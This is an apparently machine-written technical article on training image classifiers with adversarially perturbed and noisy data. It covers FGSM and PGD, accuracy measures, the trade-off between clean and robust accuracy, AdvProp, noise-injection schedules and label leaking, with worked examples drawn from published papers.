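# Training classifiers on adversarially perturbed data: which perturbations to use and in what proportions

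## What is adversarially perturbed training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, an image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "panda" or "school bus", usually with a probability. In a neural network, the output depends on a large set of numerical parameters, written together as θ. For a training example x with correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) increases as the network assigns less probability to y. Training changes θ in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training examples. Test accuracy is the fraction of correct answers on inputs not used in training.

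Adversarially perturbed training data consists of examples altered to raise a classifier's loss without changing their correct labels. Training on these examples is meant to reduce the classifier's errors on altered inputs after deployment.

The practice grew out of a weakness in image networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed changes to photographs that were too small for a person to notice, and the network's answers went wrong: a whole set of altered pictures of different things came out as "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, added a faint computed pattern, and gave both versions to GoogLeNet, an image network. For the original the network's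 answer was "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and for the altered copy it was "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the figures in *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The pattern changes each pixel by less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, so a standard PNG file could not even store it, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. (The same paper warns against a common misunderstanding: an adversarial example need not be invisible to people. It only has to be an input that someone designed to cause a mistake.)

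A perturbation is any change to an input that leaves its correct label the same. Random noise is a perturbation drawn independently of the classifier. Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a bell curve to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels white or black. Image corruption is the wider family of damage that cameras, weather and file compression do to pictures, such as blur, fog or blocky artefacts, and it is also independent of the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to raise a particular classifier's loss on a particular input.

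### Measuring a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can compute the worst small change. Write the perturbation as a list of numbers δ, one for each pixel value. Three measures of its size, called norms, recur throughout the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

Suppose an image has four grey pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, and a perturbation brightens the first by 3, darkens the second by 4 and leaves the other two unchanged. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is 4, the largest single change. Its ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, the Euclidean length. Its ℓ1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7.

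The three numbers are close together for four pixels but can be far apart for a real image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Raising every value by 1 gives a perturbation that measures 1 in ℓ∞, about 388 in ℓ2 and 150,528 in ℓ1. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives one that measures 255 in all three. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 therefore allows a faint change across the whole picture but not a large change to one value, while an ℓ1 limit of 255 does the reverse.

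That limit is the budget, ε. Here, "perturbation type" means the set S of all perturbations within the budget. The set need not be defined by a norm; small rotations or shifts of the image form another type. Papers use different pixel scales, so the same budget may be written as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 or as 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Computing one: FGSM and PGD

Both of the standard methods use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. (Training uses the gradient with respect to θ. Here θ stays fixed and the input moves.) The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes one step of full size in every coordinate, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

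$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. It computes the gradient afresh at each new point, and whenever a step leaves the budget it moves the point back to the nearest allowed one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. PGD is nearly the same as the basic iterative method in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), but that method starts at the clean image, while PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget.

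A classifier with two features illustrates both. It computes the score z = 2x₁ − x₂ and answers +1 when z is positive and −1 when z is negative. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is the correct label. For the input x = (0.5, 0.6), whose correct label is +1, the score is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the answer is right, and the loss is 0.51. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (−0.80, +0.40), so lowering the first feature or raising the second increases the loss.

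FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 keeps only the signs of the loss gradient, (−1, +1), and moves each feature by the full 0.2. The new input is (0.3, 0.8). Its score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, the loss rises to 0.80, and the classifier now predicts −1.

PGD with the same budget and a step of 0.08 first moves to (0.42, 0.68), where the score is 0.16 and the classifier is still right. The second step reaches (0.34, 0.76), where the score is −0.08 and the classifier is wrong. The third step would land on (0.26, 0.84), which is outside the budget in both features, so PGD clips it to (0.3, 0.8). FGSM found the same point in one step. The signs of a linear classifier's gradient are the same everywhere, so FGSM gives the exact worst case, as Goodfellow and colleagues note for logistic regression. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction as the input moves, so PGD's extra steps can find higher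 losses that a single step misses.

The effect of a perturbation budget depends on the norm as well as the size. With a budget of 0.2 in ℓ2, the best attack on this classifier changes the features in proportion to their weights, by about −0.18 and +0.09, and the score falls only to −0.05. With a budget of 0.2 in ℓ1, the best attack changes only the first feature, and the score falls to exactly 0, the boundary between the two answers.

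Random noise of the same size would mostly have failed here. Adding or subtracting 0.2 at random on each feature gives four equally likely scores, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and only the last is an error. With more features, random noise is far less likely to cause an error. If a linear classifier has n weights, all of size m, the sign perturbation shifts the score by εmn, because every coordinate moves the score in the same direction. Random signs largely cancel, so the typical shift is only εm√n. For a colour picture with 150,528 values, the sign perturbation's shift is 388 times larger. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that adding noise during training is a very inefficient protection against adversarial examples, since much of the noise leaves the input no harder to classify, or makes it easier.

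### Adversarial training, and training on a fixed set

Training against such perturbations has a compact statement, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for given parameters. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses parameters that make this highest loss low on average over the data D. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald and have long been studied in statistics and optimisation. If training brings the loss close to zero, no perturbation in S can cause many errors, however an attacker searches for it, but this guarantee doesn't extend to perturbations outside S.

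In practice the min-max problem becomes a loop, which Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, lay out:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute a perturbation for each one against the current parameters, for example by PGD.
3. Update the parameters by an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch, then return to the start.

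The third step treats the perturbation as fixed when updating θ, even though the perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for convex problems by showing that the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the maximising point. Deep networks are not convex and PGD only approximates the maximum, so for them the theorem is only a motivation, and the support for the loop is experimental. The loop also adds computing time, since ten steps of PGD require ten additional gradient computations before each update.

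Replacing the inner maximum with an average over random changes gives ordinary data augmentation, where the classifier trains on randomly shifted, cropped or noisy copies of the examples.

A precomputed perturbed dataset is something else again. Here a practitioner takes an already trained model with parameters θ₀, computes one perturbation for each example against that model, stores the results and trains on them:

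$$\delta_i=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta_0,x_i+\delta,y_i),\qquad \min_{\theta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

This takes much less compute, because the attack runs only once and every later training run can reuse its output. But the maximum is now taken at θ₀, and training moves θ away from it. In the two-feature example, retraining on the stored perturbed point (0.3, 0.8) might produce a classifier with the score −x₁ + x₂. The clean input then scores 0.1, which is correct, and the stored point scores 0.5, so it is now easier to classify than the clean one. Yet a fresh attack with the same budget moves the clean input to (0.7, 0.4), where the score is −0.3. The new classifier gets every example in its training set right but is as vulnerable as the old one, in a different direction. Recomputing the perturbations at every training step is meant to prevent this.

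Some methods fall between using a fixed set of adversarial examples and recomputing them all at every step. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the training data and replaced part of it with newly computed ones as training went on. The term "adversarial training" is also used loosely. Kurakin and colleagues define it as training on adversarial examples, which would include a fixed set, although their own algorithm computes new examples from the current network at every step. Here "adversarial training" always means training in which the examples are recomputed.

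### Accuracy has five meanings

Let (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N) be the test examples, f(x) the label that the classifier gives to x, and A₁ to A_n attacks for n perturbation types, so that A_i(x_j) is the altered version of test input x_j under type i. The symbol **1**{…} counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy and the robust accuracy for type i are then

$$\mathrm{Clean}=\frac1N\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\{f(x_j)=y_j\},\qquad \mathrm{Rob}_i=\frac1N\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\{f(A_i(x_j))=y_j\}$$

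A robust accuracy means little without the perturbation type, the perturbation budget and the attack method. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, because an attack can miss errors. One cause is gradient masking, in which the shape of the loss surface makes gradients a poor guide for attacks, so the model looks more robust than it is.

With several types there are three ways to combine the results:

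$$\mathrm{Average}=\frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{Rob}_i,\qquad \mathrm{Worst\text{-}type}=\min_i \mathrm{Rob}_i,\qquad \mathrm{Union}=\frac1N\sum_j\min_i\mathbf 1\{f(A_i(x_j))=y_j\}$$

Worst-type accuracy takes the minimum over perturbation types once for the whole test set, while union accuracy takes it separately for each input, so a single successful attack is enough to count that input as an error. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images, and an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3 while a rotation succeeds on images 4 and 5. The robust accuracies are 70% and 80%, so the average is 75%, the worst-type accuracy is 70%, and the union accuracy is 50%. If the rotation had instead succeeded on images 1 and 2, the union accuracy would have been 70% and the other figures would have stayed the same. Union accuracy never exceeds worst-type accuracy, which never exceeds the average.

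Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the average and the union in terms of error rates. They regard the union as the more natural measure for security because an attacker can choose a different perturbation type for each input. Their "max" error rate is one minus the union accuracy, not the error rate for the worst single perturbation type over the whole test set.

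### The choices in front of a practitioner

Most of the training schemes in this field fit one formula, in which the loss on clean examples and the losses on n perturbation types each get a weight:

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\rho\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\big],\qquad \sum_i p_i=1$$

The first choice is the generator A_i, which may be random noise, FGSM, PGD or something else, along with its budget and whether perturbations are computed afresh or stored. The second is the perturbed share ρ, the fraction of training examples that are perturbed. The weight of those examples in the loss is a separate setting. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, perturb 16 of the 32 images in each batch but multiply the loss on those 16 by 0.3, so the perturbed half carries about 23% of the total weight.

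The mixing proportions p_i matter only when there is more than one perturbation type. They matter then because increasing robustness to one type can reduce robustness to others, as Tramèr and Boneh prove for a simple classification task.

Which settings of ρ and p_i are good depends on the target accuracy measure, which the formula does not include. For example, one mixture can have higher average accuracy than another but lower union accuracy.

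## When does training on perturbed data raise test accuracy?

The effect of training on perturbed data depends on the test inputs. On attacked inputs, adversarial training can raise accuracy by tens of percentage points, though the gain may almost disappear when the test attack is stronger than the training attack. On corrupted images, training with random noise or adversarial perturbations usually helps, often by a few points. On clean inputs, the effect is small and can be positive or negative. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the same recipe raised one network's accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered another's by 3.2.

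### Perturbations act as penalties

For a small perturbation δ, a second-order Taylor expansion of the loss around the clean input gives

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Suppose δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The linear term averages to zero, because positive and negative draws are equally likely. Draws for different coordinates are independent, so only the diagonal of H survives the averaging:

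$$\mathbb E_\delta\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Training on noisy inputs therefore approximates training on clean ones with an added charge for curvature.

With an adversarial perturbation the linear term doesn't cancel. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step makes it as large as possible, so to first order

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL\|_1$$

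The noise penalty is proportional to σ² and the adversarial penalty is proportional to ε, so the adversarial penalty is much larger for small perturbations.

The curvature term has an awkward property, which Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, set out to deal with. Second derivatives can be negative without limit, so a learning algorithm that minimised this term directly could run into trouble. For a network output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f − t)², the noise term is

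$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(\|\nabla_x f\|_2^2+(f-t)\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x^2 f)\Big)$$

Only the second part can be negative. Near the best fit, f(x) equals the average target at x, so the second part averages out, leaving a penalty on the squared slope of the network's output. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, an older technique for favouring smooth solutions. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, had already described noise as blurring the function the network learns, and noted that training with noise needs many more sample presentations to average over it. Bishop proposed minimising the penalised error directly as a practical alternative to adding noise.

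For a logistic classifier both penalties take a simple form. Let the score be z = w·x and let q = 1/(1 + e^(yz)) be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Then

$$\text{noise: }\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,q(1-q)\,\|w\|_2^2,\qquad \text{worst }\ell_\infty\text{ perturbation: }\varepsilon\,q\,\|w\|_1$$

Take the two-feature classifier from the previous section, with weights (2, −1) and the input (0.5, 0.6), for which q is 0.40. Noise with σ = 0.2 adds about 0.02 × 0.24 × 5 = 0.024 to a loss of 0.51. The worst perturbation with ε = 0.2 adds about 0.2 × 0.40 × 3 = 0.24, ten times as much. (The exact increase is 0.29, because the loss curves upward along the way.)

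Both penalties fade when the classifier is confidently right, but only the noise penalty fades when it is confidently wrong. At q = 0.98, the noise penalty in this example drops to 0.002, while the adversarial penalty rises to 0.59. A model that gets many of its training examples wrong therefore incurs the full adversarial penalty on each of them. The noise penalty depends on the squared ℓ2 norm, which falls fastest when the largest weights shrink. The adversarial penalty depends on the ℓ1 norm, which falls equally fast whichever weight shrinks, so adversarial training can push the weights of weakly predictive features to zero.

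### Clean inputs: overfitting and underfitting

Test error is training error plus the gap between the two. A penalty on slope or curvature usually raises training error a little, because the model can no longer fit its examples as closely, but it also narrows the gap, because the model learns fewer accidental patterns. Test error therefore falls if the model overfits, since it has a small training error and a wide gap. A model that underfits has little gap to narrow, and the penalty keeps it from learning some real patterns.

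Earlier papers had reported that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on small datasets, but in 2016 Kurakin and colleagues found that it lowered the clean accuracy of an Inception v3 network on ImageNet from 78.4% to 77.6%. One possible explanation they offer is that adversarial training acts as an added penalty, which hurts a network more if it still makes many errors on its training set. State-of-the-art ImageNet networks did so at the time. A deeper version of the network lost slightly less accuracy, falling from 78.7% to 78.1%, which fits this explanation.

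The training in their experiments already included three other regularisers: dropout (switching off random units), label smoothing and weight decay. Removing dropout or label smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points. This fits less well with the idea that the network simply had too much regularisation, because removing some should then have raised clean accuracy.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tested the idea more directly by varying the number of training examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. The early benefit was weaker on photographs (CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet). Tsipras and colleagues suggest that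 insensitivity to small pixel changes matters less for those tasks. If so, raising clean accuracy takes both a small dataset and a perturbation that a good classifier for the task would ignore anyway.

There are also contrary results on small datasets. Di, Yu and Tian (2018), in *Towards Adversarial Training with Moderate Performance Improvement for Neural Network Classification*, found that training with FGSM raised the clean error of a small network on MNIST from 0.50% to 0.60%, and that of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% to 4.2%. Random noise that scaled each pixel value up or down by a fixed fraction lowered the same errors to 0.28% and 2.7%. The preprint is short and doesn't give its FGSM budgets, and a large budget could produce these increases in error. It is therefore weaker evidence than Tsipras and colleagues' experiment.

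### Attacked inputs, and the conflict with clean accuracy

The Inception network lost 0.8 points on clean images, but its accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. Against a multi-step attack with the same budget, its accuracy rose only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

If the regularisation account is right, the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness should fade with enough data and a large enough network. Tsipras and colleagues construct a task in which it provably doesn't. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p = 0.95. Each of the other d features is only weakly related to the label and follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

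With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of the faint features has the right sign about 51% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages them is therefore nearly perfect on clean inputs. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η = 0.06 moves the mean of every faint feature from ηy to −ηy, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely changes the first feature, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

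No classifier can escape this trade in their model. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta=19\,\delta$$

At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and at 96% it is at most 76%. These limits arise because two kinds of input have exactly the same distribution: attacked inputs whose first feature is right and whose faint features all point the wrong way, and clean inputs from the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell them apart, so when it gets one right it gets the other wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second only 5% of clean ones, so giving up one percentage point of clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy by as much as 19 points.

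The data distribution itself causes this conflict, so it remains even with unlimited data. But the model also assumes that no classifier is both accurate and robust, which may not be true for natural photographs. People seem to be both, though Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines exploit brittle features that people ignore. They also found that when linear classifiers were trained on MNIST, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation, as one would expect from an ℓ1 penalty.

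### Does more data remove the conflict?

One reply is that robust training simply needs more examples. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) describes an earlier proof for a task with two Gaussian clouds of data. The proof shows that the number of examples needed for robust training grows at least in proportion to the number of features, while ordinary training needs only a constant number.

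Their own results show that the reply depends on the size of the perturbation budget ε. They also study two Gaussian clouds, with means at +μ and −μ in each feature, using a linear loss that rewards a large score for the correct label. When ε is well below μ, more data always lowers the clean test loss. When ε is a little below μ, the loss falls, rises, then falls again as the training set grows, and the rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. When ε exceeds μ, more data eventually only raises the loss.

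A single feature is enough to show how that last case arises. Adversarial training in this model keeps a weight on the feature only if the absolute value of the sample mean of yx is larger than ε. Say μ = 1 and ε = 1.5. In a small sample the mean sometimes exceeds 1.5 by luck, and the classifier keeps a useful feature. In a large sample the mean settles near 1, and training correctly drops the feature because an attack could overturn it. The faint features of Tsipras and colleagues are in the same position, since the perturbation budget there is twice the features' mean.

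The linear loss is a crude proxy for accuracy because it keeps decreasing as scores rise on examples the classifier already gets right. But Min and colleagues find matching weak and strong regimes in a second model that counts errors. They also say that perturbations in practice are usually smaller than the signal, so most real budgets are in the regimes where more data helps, at least eventually.

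### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, attributed the drop in accuracy on clean images to batch normalisation. Most image networks of that period used this layer, which rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so if a batch contains both, the layer computes statistics that suit neither.

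AdvProp gives the network a second set of normalisation layers for adversarial images, while clean and adversarial images share all the other layers. For each batch of clean images, it uses PGD to compute adversarial versions with the second set in use. It then computes the loss on the clean images with the first set and on the adversarial images with the second, and updates the parameters to reduce the sum. At test time, the network uses only the first set.

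On ResNet-50, which belongs to an older family of image networks, conventional training on clean and adversarial images together lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 76.7% to 73.5%, while AdvProp raised it to 77.1%. On the larger ResNet-152, conventional training lowered accuracy by 2.0 points from a baseline of 79.0%, and AdvProp raised it by 0.8 points. Since both methods used the same network, attack and number of adversarial images in each comparison, a shortage of capacity can't be the whole explanation for the drop under conventional training.

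In the stronger EfficientNet family, the largest standard model, B7, rose from 84.5% to 85.2% with AdvProp. But joint training without separate statistics already gave 85.1%, so the second set of layers added only 0.1 points there. Xie and colleagues attribute the rest of the reversal to stronger networks and a much smaller perturbation budget (4, where earlier work had used 16). Size alone isn't enough, since ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points under conventional joint training. Xie and colleagues leave the role of architecture open.

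Small models did best with very mild attacks. The smallest, B0, reached 77.3% accuracy with no adversarial images, 77.6% with an attack budget of 1, and 77.1% with a budget of 4. The headline comparison uses the best budget for each network, chosen on the same validation images used to measure the reported accuracy, so the smallest gains are somewhat doubtful.

AdvProp helped more on distorted images. It lowered B7's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, which covers 15 types of corruption at five severities, from 59.4% to 52.9%, while conventional joint training lowered it only to 56.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, AdvProp raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%.

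AdvProp shows that training on adversarial images need not lower clean accuracy. It doesn't settle the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe, because Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on clean and distorted images but not under attack. AdvProp also needs more compute than ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs (passes through the training data) to match an ordinary computing budget reduced its accuracy to 66.8%.

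### Corrupted images, and alternating clean and noisy epochs

Random perturbations take far less compute than adversarial ones because they don't require running an attack. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal et al., 2023) compared many kinds of training noise, applied to the inputs and elsewhere in the network, and tuned each kind separately. In image classification, almost all of them lowered the error on clean images. The best were AugMix, which applies chains of random image edits, and random crops and flips. In some cases these halved the error on CIFAR-10. The ranking stayed much the same on corrupted images.

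The ranking of noise types on images didn't hold for other kinds of data. Dropout was among the best for text classification. For tables of numbers, Gaussian noise in the weights, activations or inputs worked best in regression, and most kinds of noise barely changed the error in classification.

*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, July 2026) changes the training schedule rather than the noise. The method alternates five epochs on clean images with one epoch in which every image is noisy. Because noisy images can produce sudden large gradients, it rescales the gradient of each noisy update to 0.4 times the length of recent clean gradients. This adds almost no computation.

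They trained a convolutional WideResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They also fine-tuned a pretrained convolutional ResNet50 and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches linked by attention, on ImageNet. The figures are error percentages averaged over five runs.

| Network | Test images | Clean epochs only | With Gaussian epochs | With impulse epochs |
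|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | clean | 25.7 | 24.9 | 24.8 |
| WideResNet | corrupted | 52.6 | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| ResNet50 | clean | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| ResNet50 | corrupted | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| ViT | clean | 20.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| ViT | corrupted | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.7 |

Every figure improves, but the standard errors run from 0.1 to 0.4 points, so some of the gains on clean images are hard to distinguish from chance. The gains on corrupted images are mostly clearer, and familiarity with noise doesn't fully explain them. When Wiemann and colleagues leave the noise corruptions out of the CIFAR-100 test, the error still falls by 3.9 points with Gaussian epochs and 3.3 with impulse epochs.

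Wiemann and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do better when trained with impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, and attention networks with Gaussian noise. They argue that convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods and can come to rely on individual pixels, which impulse noise destroys. Transformers tend to use broad features of the image, and Gaussian noise obscures the faint ones. The rule holds for both ImageNet networks but fails for corrupted CIFAR-100 images, on which the convolutional WideResNet did better with Gaussian noise.

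The wrong noise can also raise clean error. Adding impulse epochs to other training methods for the ViT did so in three cases out of four, for example from 19.9% to 20.3% with Cutout, which masks patches of the image. Noise epochs also don't replace richer image edits. AugMix alone cut the WideResNet's corruption error from 52.6% to 36.9%, and adding Gaussian epochs lowered it only to 35.3%.

Their derivation extends the penalty argument to impulse noise. With pixel values between 0 and 1, and a probability s that the noise hits a given pixel, the average change to a pixel is s(½ − x), which is not zero unless the pixel is mid-grey, so a gradient term remains alongside the curvature term:

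$$s\,\big(\tfrac12-x\big)^{\top}\nabla_xL$$

They interpret this as a penalty on sensitivity to high-contrast pixels, which is a little generous because the term can be negative and they connect it to the gradient's size only through an upper bound. Their noise also replaces up to 65% of pixels, far from the small perturbations for which a Taylor expansion is reliable.

The rescaling turns out to matter as much as the schedule. Without it, the WideResNet with Gaussian epochs had a clean error of 27.6%, worse than clean training, while its corruption error fell further, to 43.1%. Larger noisy updates buy accuracy on corrupted images with accuracy on clean ones, and the clean gain appears only when those updates are small. (The frequency of the noisy epochs works in a similar way.)

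### Which data distributions benefit from noise?

All the gains in clean accuracy so far depend on limited data or imperfect optimisation. A classifier that had learnt the true label probabilities would already make the fewest possible errors on clean inputs, and training with noise could only move it away from those probabilities. Noise in training could still help such a classifier if its inputs were also noisy in use.

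Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which gives a provable guarantee that small perturbations won't change the predicted class. Practitioners nearly always train the underlying classifier on noisy data too. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) asked when this lowers the clean error of the final vote. For two classes, the answer depends on what they call the interference distance, roughly the distance between separate regions that belong to the same class.

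In one example, inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 2.5. Class 1 occupies the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2.5, and the rest of the line, including the empty parts outside the input range, is class 0. The vote uses uniform noise over a window 4.5 wide. Class 1 covers at most 2 of the window's 4.5 units, so the vote always returns class 0 and is wrong on 80% of inputs. If the underlying classifier is trained with uniform noise over a window 1.2 wide, most of the noisy examples around the gap come from class 1, so the classifier labels the gap class 1 too. Class 1 then covers an unbroken 2.5 units, and the vote returns class 1 everywhere between 0 and 2.5. It is wrong only on the 20% of inputs that lie in the gap.

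If the gap is 1.5 wide instead of 0.5, the same training noise is too small to span it. The classifier doesn't change, class 0 wins every vote, and training with noise gives no improvement.

Pal and Sulam prove general versions of both outcomes. For some distributions with well-separated regions, noisy training always raises the clean error of the vote, because it shrinks each region before the vote shrinks it again. Some amount of training noise lowers that error for other distributions, whose regions are closely packed. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that real images have closely packed regions. They also found that tuning the noise levels for training and for the vote separately gave better results than the common practice of using the same level for both.

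## Which method of generating perturbations should be used?

Perturbations computed in many steps are the most dependable choice against an attacker who can study the network, but training on them takes about three times as long as training on one-step perturbations. One-step training can come close to the same robustness, though without safeguards that robustness may collapse partway through training. Random noise takes almost no computation to generate. It gives little protection against attacks computed on the network itself, but it is the better choice when most inputs will be clean or corrupted.

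### Random changes and worst-case changes

The effects of random-sign perturbations largely cancel, as in the first section's example of a linear classifier with equal weights. The same holds to first order for a deep network's loss. If all d entries of the loss's input gradient have equal magnitude, a worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation changes the loss about √d times as much as a typical random-sign perturbation of the same size. For a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 55 times as much. To match an attack of 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, a typical random-sign perturbation would have to change each value by about 443 levels, which exceeds the scale's range.

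The ratio is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm, so it is largest when all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude. If the gradient is nonzero for only a tenth of the pixel values, and equal in magnitude across them, the ratio drops to about 18, which is still large.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether training on random noise helps. They trained an ImageNet network on perturbations of the same size as FGSM's but with random signs, then attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8. It classified 35.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 37.9% for a network trained without perturbations. Training on normally distributed noise gave 34.4%, while training on the best one-step adversarial perturbations gave about 76%.

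### Label leaking

FGSM can be a flawed generator even for training against FGSM, where it seems the obvious choice. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of attacked ones. An attack should make images harder to classify, so something had clearly gone wrong.

FGSM has a problem: it uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. For the two-feature classifier from the first section, with the score 2x₁ − x₂, FGSM with a budget of 0.2 adds (−0.2, +0.2) to an input labelled +1 and (+0.2, −0.2) to an input labelled −1. With only two features, a classifier can't tell the perturbation apart from the original input. But an image has thousands of values, and a network that trains on FGSM images can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. Kurakin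 and colleagues call this label leaking.

They found that the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label. One such attack takes a single step towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

$$x^{adv}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

With this attack in both training and testing, accuracy was, as expected, higher on clean images (77.3%) than on attacked ones (73.4%). A step towards a random class worked about equally well. When the network's own prediction replaced the correct label, accuracy under FGSM was only 40.9%, barely above the figure without adversarial training. So they recommend using the least likely or a random class to generate training images, and suggest using the predicted label to measure robustness.

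Iterative attacks didn't leak labels either, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. Label leaking is easy to miss on small problems. On MNIST, an FGSM-trained classifier leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, which was fewer than its ordinary adversarial errors.

### One-step training against many-step attacks

Even without the leak, one-step training gives little protection against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on the least-likely-class step, then attacked it by repeating that step many times, one pixel level at a time. Training raised accuracy from 23.3% to 29.1% at a budget of 2 levels and from 0.7% to 1.5% at 16 levels. Against the basic iterative method, which moves away from the correct label, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget they tried (e.g. 25.2% versus 28.1% at 4 levels).

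One-step training lowers the loss at the single point the step reaches, leaving many other points within the perturbation budget for a multi-step attack to find.

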